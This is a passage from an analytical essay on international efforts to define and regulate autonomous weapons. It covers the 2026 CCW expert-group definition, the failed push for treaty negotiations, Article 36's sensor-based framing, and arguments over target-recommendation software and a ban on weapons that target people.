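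The GGE's last session opened on 31 August 2026, and delegations soon returned to the definition, now paragraph 25 of the draft report. Germany had tried in 2018 and 2019 to limit the subject to machines that did not yet exist, but its delegate now wanted the characterisation to be "broader rather than too narrow", according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

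Much of the argument concerned an exclusion for cases in which people have already decided on a specific target or group of targets. Ireland called this a loophole. Its delegate argued that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed wording that would take the moment and circumstances of the attack into account, and Ireland, Nigeria and New Zealand were among those that supported it or found it useful. This is essentially Moyes's argument about area and duration, but the delegations were using it to decide which weapons a treaty should cover, whereas he had used it mainly to decide how commanders should operate them.

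Bangladesh wanted to replace "specific group of targets" with "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each individual target and not just a category. The chair kept his wording but put an interpretation on record before the report was adopted, according to a second United Nations transcript. Under that interpretation, a "specific group" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the definition covers the system.

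The chair's distinction is close to Moyes's contrast between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what", but it would classify some weapons differently. Both definitions cover the Harop, a loitering munition that can fly over an area for a long time in search of targets that match a profile, if its users specify only a type of target. Moyes told the Lords that such systems were on the boundaries of what Article 36 would accept. The definitions could give different results if a gun crew fired BONUS shells at a tank column it had identified. Article 36's category includes the shells, but under the chair's interpretation a government could say that the exclusion applied because the crew had chosen a specific group of targets.

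The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the final definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Like the December draft, the final definition depends on whether a system can perform the three functions without an operator intervening. It adds that the system must be able to do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and describes the weapons and components simply as "operating together".

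The phrase about loss of life is a setback for Article 36, which had objected to using "lethal" to define these weapons. The phrase may exclude few weapons, since the chair said that the definition depended on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, and most weapons can kill. Still, a government could claim that the definition excludes a missile-defence system that can strike only unmanned missiles.

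In another respect, the definition is very broad. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari took to mean that the weapon needed them to work. The final wording allows a looser combination. In a network, one sensor may find a target and another confirm it before a launcher elsewhere fires, and different equipment may do each job the next time. Sari doubts that anyone could always say in advance which combination counts as the weapon. He adds that states might have to legally review non-weapon equipment simply because it could feed data into a weapon. Article 36 had raised a related point in 2024 with its example of the drone and the separate computer.

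Governments differed on how important this agreement was. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25 was descriptive and left future definitions open. It also maintained that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

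### The Review Conference of November 2026

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching those negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, but the negotiations did not begin. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

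In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how the mandate shrank during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he blames the United States as well as Russia. The Associated Press attributes the same accusation to activists. Neither account suggests that the choice between defining the weapons by their sensors and defining them by "identify, select and engage" affected the outcome. The states that blocked stronger language objected to any binding rules, so a better definition could not have satisfied them.

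Supporters of a treaty have another route within the convention. Stop Killer Robots had pointed out in August that any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and that the agreement of 65 parties would be enough to convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By its count, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. That is only one more than required, and a government willing to negotiate by consensus might not vote to go ahead over Russian and American objections.

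A conference of that kind could also reopen the question of weapons that target people. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, calls for states to reopen it and argues for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

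## What objections did the framing meet, and do the replies hold?

Some critics object that broad definitions of autonomous weapons cover weapons that armed forces have used for decades, and others that they leave out the software that now proposes targets. Few of these critics name Article 36, but much of their criticism applies to its sensor-based category. The proposed ban on targeting people has met separate objections about the law of war and the accuracy of machines.

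### Does the category cover too many weapons?

Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, put the first objection to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in March 2023. He thought it very difficult to write a definition that excluded existing weapons, because many of the definitions then in circulation would cover radar-homing and anti-radiation missiles in service since the 1980s. He also thought the definitions emphasised the wrong thing. One could call a landmine autonomous, but he was more worried about the artificial intelligence in newer systems, including those a person supervises.

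Lubell was criticising definitions in general, and Article 36's category would cover only some of the missiles he discusses. It includes an anti-radiation missile that searches for any signal of a certain type, but not one whose operator has picked out a particular radar signal. The treaty could therefore cover the same missile on one mission but not the next, as with the armed drone in Article 36's example. That makes the category better suited to rules on how to use a weapon than to rules on what a government may buy.

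Lubell preferred to clarify principles that apply to every weapon. But when the Bishop of Coventry asked whether lawmakers needed an agreed definition, Lubell accepted that a treaty on a particular category "absolutely" has to define it. His advice therefore supports working on existing law instead of a treaty, but it doesn't offer treaty negotiators a better definition.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the same hearing that she saw no problem in a definition that covered current weapons. She wanted a broad definition for everything that needs rules and narrower ones for whatever a treaty would ban. Minor had given a similar answer in the first episode of the Article 36 podcast. Missile-defence systems already work this way, but she was concerned that armed forces would extend the process to larger areas, longer periods and other kinds of target. A treaty that exempted today's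 systems by name would not address that change.

In February 2020, Stop Killer Robots gave governments the most direct assurance, in a set of questions and answers by Bonnie Docherty. She explained that the treaty's scope was broad but that its restrictions would apply only to weapons that are objectionable by design and weapons that people could use without meaningful human control. She discussed Iron Dome and Phalanx, which both work within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, fire at munitions and not at people, and allow a human override. She wrote that the final treaty "would be unlikely to restrict their use".

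This would only partly reassure a state that had to accept the scope before seeing the rules. "Unlikely" is a forecast by campaigners, and Docherty left states to decide during negotiations how existing systems fit in. A crew could also leave a Phalanx running for too long or in the wrong place, which would seem to put the gun in her second group. In its leaflet of that October, Article 36 stated more exactly that a navy would keep Phalanx but would have to accept limits on its use.

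A government that disliked the final rules could refuse to join. But Docherty promised that a treaty would "influence states not party", and a cautious defence ministry might take that as a warning. Article 36's 2024 submission would not reassure the ministry either, because it proposed setting the rules first and evaluating specific technologies against them afterwards. The ministry would be better reassured by treaty text that set out when missile defence remains lawful, much as the Convention on Cluster Munitions lists technical criteria for the weapons it exempts.

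The assurance also creates a problem for campaigners. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was a missile-defence system too. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined four systems involved in failures. They concluded that an unspoken norm had emerged that treats a reduced human role in targeting decisions as acceptable. Docherty had suggested that assessing existing systems might help states work out what meaningful human control requires. If Bode and Watts are right, states that used these systems as their model could write the reduced role into the treaty.

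In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), the political scientist Frank Sauer gave two reasons why regulation through the CCW is so hard: it requires new diplomatic language, and states are reluctant to give up the military value of autonomy. Article 36's framing helps with the language, but the complaint that its definition is too broad probably owes more to states' reluctance. In September 2026, governments accepted a definition that covers many existing weapons, in a report that imposed no new binding rules on them.

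### Does it leave out the software that proposes targets?

Daragh Murray, of Queen Mary University of London, told the Lords committee that he worried more about definitions that were too narrow. He described an attack in which AI identifies a target from intelligence, the target goes through a selection process, and an ordinary fighter jet strikes it. In such an attack, only the identification may be autonomous. Murray was speaking about definitions in general, but his example falls outside Article 36's category if people decide where and when the jet strikes.

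Hinds defended this exclusion, arguing that decision-support software informs the person who selects and attacks a target but does not replace them. The Stop Killer Robots campaign agrees. Its *Frequently asked questions*, a later page than Docherty's, classes Israel's Habsora and Lavender and the American Project Maven as data-processing systems that fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. It also excludes rifle-mounted systems such as SmartShooter's SMASH, which lock on to a target that a person has chosen and fire on that person's command.

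Yet the campaign also warns on that page that people may trust a machine's proposals too much, and that pressure for speed leaves them less time to think. If an officer approves nearly every proposal within seconds, the people under attack are hardly better protected than from a weapon that fires by itself. A treaty could then regulate a simple anti-vehicle mine but ignore software that supplies targets for a whole air campaign.

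Article 36's definition may cover the worst of these cases. Moyes excluded guided missiles in 2019 because their operators had assessed the sensor data. An officer who approves a strike without looking at the data has not assessed them, so the system arguably falls under the definition. This would be hard to prove because an investigator would have to find out how closely the officer had looked.

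Turek's proposal to regulate the targeting system itself, even when it only suggests targets, is a more direct solution. She would define an autonomous weapon as a system that applies force automatically on the basis of a "sensor-based targeting system", and the treaty could then apply its rules to each component. Her paper probably dates from between mid-2021 and mid-2022, judging by its place below a June 2022 paper in Article 36's list of publications, which appears to run from newest to oldest.

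Turek's approach would change how the treaty applies to the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) recount in the podcast episode *Machines not targeting people* that the manufacturer added a step requiring a person's approval because its customers asked for it. When an operator assesses and approves each shot, the gun falls outside Article 36's original category. Under Turek's approach, the treaty would still regulate the cameras and software that pick out a person, and the operator would have to be independent enough for the approval to be meaningful.

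Even this would miss some target-recommendation software. The campaign notes that these systems can use telecommunications data as well as satellite images and drone footage, and phone records are not sensor data in the ordinary sense. In its March position paper, the ICRC (2026) describes strikes triggered by "environmental inputs", a looser phrase than the "sensor information" it used in 2021, but it applies the phrase only to weapons.

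Article 36 has since treated target recommendation as a separate problem. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI-driven systems until international rules exist. They want those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and to recognise people's right to keep their personal data out of such systems. States would also have to be open about the AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause.

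The Stop Killer Robots campaign has similarly extended its mandate to decision-support systems, but a treaty on autonomous weapons remains its primary objective. In the campaign's *Annual Report 2025*, its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent, continues through algorithms that can target individuals, and ends with autonomous weapons.

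Neither organisation has rewritten the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that only makes recommendations. The additions do create a tension in Article 36's approach, because the organisation has long maintained that an autonomous weapons system need not use AI, yet it identifies the new problem by the use of AI. Some limit of this kind is necessary, since the concern would otherwise also cover a human analyst who recommends targets from a map, but it risks the argument over technology that the sensor definition had avoided.

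Combining everything in one treaty would probably be worse. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that armed forces already use AI and other computer tools at every stage of targeting, from finding possible targets to the attack. A treaty that covered all of this would regulate a large part of military intelligence work, and governments that already find the scope too broad would have a much stronger case.

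### Can a commander verify a target in advance?

Sari also criticises the GGE's definition of autonomous weapons. In NATO doctrine, target selection is a long process rather than a single choice. Commanders issue guidance, staff find and describe candidates, a review checks whether each is lawful, and planners rank those that remain. Just before the attack, the crew confirms that the object in front of it is the one on the list. Sari expects autonomous weapons to do only some of this work, mostly towards the end, such as matching an object to a profile that people have chosen.

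He therefore wants the definition to depend more on how the operator and the system divide the work than on how negotiators join the words "identify", "select" and "engage". The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) similarly complains that the GGE debated "identify" for two years without settling what target selection consists of. Article 36's definition does fairly well by this standard, because it specifies that the person leaves where and when force occurs to the system.

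Sari's legal conclusions are harder for Article 36 to accommodate. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character and singling out the particular person or object. He argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object attacked, and so continues until that target is identified. If a commander sends a weapon to look for a type of vehicle, nobody yet knows which vehicle it will find. Sari therefore argues that the commander cannot finish verifying the target when activating the weapon, but he reads the ICRC as expecting this.

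Moyes's approach relies heavily on commanders' judgement before an attack, and limits the weapon's area and duration of use to keep that judgement valid. Where only warships are present, commanders may be able to decide nearly everything in advance except which ship the weapon finds. On a road with civilian traffic they can decide much less, and the legality of the strike may depend on the machine's match. Article 36 insists that people cannot hand legal reasoning to machines. If Sari is right, it must either accept that machines perform part of the verification or rule out such attacks. Moyes tentatively suggested banning use where civilian and military objects are mixed, which would rule them out.

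### Should a treaty ban weapons that target people?

Verification is especially difficult when the target is a person, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. Maya Brehm argued for a complete ban in *Targeting people*, her November 2019 paper for Article 36.

Brehm feared first that weapons would strike the wrong people. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and judging whether they are doing so depends on context that sensors cannot easily capture. Brehm argued that detecting a firearm would not settle the question, even together with the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. She drew a comparison with "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men who show characteristics associated with terrorism. People still intervene before each of these strikes, yet critics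 have found that the categories used put civilian men of "military age" at particular risk.

Attempts to prevent such mistakes could also weaken protection. An army might clear an area and let the weapon attack anyone who remained. Brehm worried that this would shift the burden of proof onto the people found there. Moyes had raised a similar objection to software that spares ambulances. Brehm was equally sceptical of promised technical solutions such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "Ethical Governor", software intended to prevent unlawful attacks.

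Brehm's most fundamental argument applies even when the weapon makes no mistake. If a weapon kills a soldier because a heat pattern matched its target profile, it has handled a human being as a set of data. No person considered that soldier at the time, and it may be impossible to give an adequate reason for that particular death. The law lets commanders spare a lawful target, and Brehm thought they gave up this discretion by fixing the decision in an algorithm.

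The obvious objection is that the law of war permits attacks on enemy soldiers. Brehm agrees, and Moyes conceded in the podcast with Minor and colleagues that existing law does not straightforwardly require the ban, which he defends on moral and precautionary grounds. This concession weakens the case for the ban only a little, because states have restricted weapons before because of their effects on people who may lawfully be killed. Brehm's examples include exploding bullets and blinding lasers.

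Others argue that machines might be more accurate than soldiers. Murray told the Lords that AI could produce "far better results", since it can take in more information and does not suffer from fatigue, adrenaline or a desire for revenge. But the tasks he thought might suit it, identifying an enemy tank and responding to an incoming rocket, do not involve recognising a person. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that nearly every critique of these weapons assumes an idealised soldier, who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Neither man was answering Article 36 specifically, but Heller's point bears on Brehm's argument about discretion, since a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may exercise very little of it.

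Hinds replied to Murray that the claim that machines would be more accurate lacked empirical evidence and compared a bad human decision with a hypothetically good machine one. This reply is fair, but it does not show that machines would do worse, and new evidence could overturn it.

Lubell's argument at the same hearing holds up better. Precision weapons may reduce the harm from a given strike, but they have also made strikes lawful that would once have caused too much civilian damage. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes still harms more civilians if its owner attacks three times as often. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (2022) also points out that algorithms have produced racist and sexist results without malfunctioning, so a weapon that feels no anger could still repeatedly single out one group. The campaign's usual answer, that people once made similar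 claims for landmines and cluster munitions, is weaker because it does not show that the claims are wrong this time.

Dignity is therefore a stronger argument for the ban than accuracy. Sauer and his fellow political scientist Elvira Rosert had advised campaigners to rely on it in a 2019 article subtitled "Put Human Dignity First". The dignity argument is also open to objection, because an artillery crew that shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it either. Article 36 can answer that somebody decided to attack that trench at that time and could have decided otherwise. The difference is real but fairly small, and a government that gives it little weight will need another reason to accept the ban.

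Moyes's other reason is political. Many of the treaty's obligations would be open-ended, but a rule against using sensors to target people is easy to understand and could put pressure even on states that never joined. Few armed forces have adopted such weapons, so he thought the time was right for the rule. Minor took the sentry gun customers' wish for an approval step as a sign of an emerging norm. This is weak evidence, because the customers were worried that the gun would make a mistake, and better sensors might change their minds.

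In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2020), Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They argued that a strategy modelled on those earlier campaigns was unlikely to work, because autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have and is therefore harder to stigmatise than a single device. Article 36's broad category takes account of this, but its ban on targeting people returns to the older model of prohibiting one recognisable thing.

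A ban on anti-personnel systems could also serve governments that want a narrow treaty. Brehm cited a German army paper from October 2019 that suggested it would be enough to prohibit "lethal" anti-personnel systems. She disagreed, because many of her concerns also applied to weapons aimed at objects. In its briefing for the March 2025 GGE session, Article 36 (2025) listed two major gaps in the draft text. The text did not give serious attention to anti-personnel systems, and it did not clearly require users to understand a system and its effects. On anti-personnel systems, Article 36 asked states for "further consideration", a milder request than a ban.

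The proposed ban would not apply to weapons that strike vehicles or buildings with people inside. Minor explained in the podcast that the ban was aimed at systems that sense people and reduce them to objects, and that the treaty's other rules would deal with the rest. The distinction makes no difference to a tank's crew, but some of Article 36's reasons support it. A tank is a military object by design, its status changes less easily than a soldier's, and a profile of its hull cannot discriminate by sex or skin colour. The dignity argument supports the distinction less well, because nobody considers the crew as individuals either. But there is a practical reason for the limit, since a wider ban would cover BONUS and other anti-tank weapons, and governments would again complain that it was too broad.

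A weapon that homes in on one person's phone would test this line, because it detects an object but the attacker wants to kill whoever is carrying it. Brehm's paper describes sensors that capture "proxy indicators" for human beings, and a phone signal could reasonably count as one. The treaty would have to make that explicit, or designers could avoid the ban by building the profile around something the person carries.
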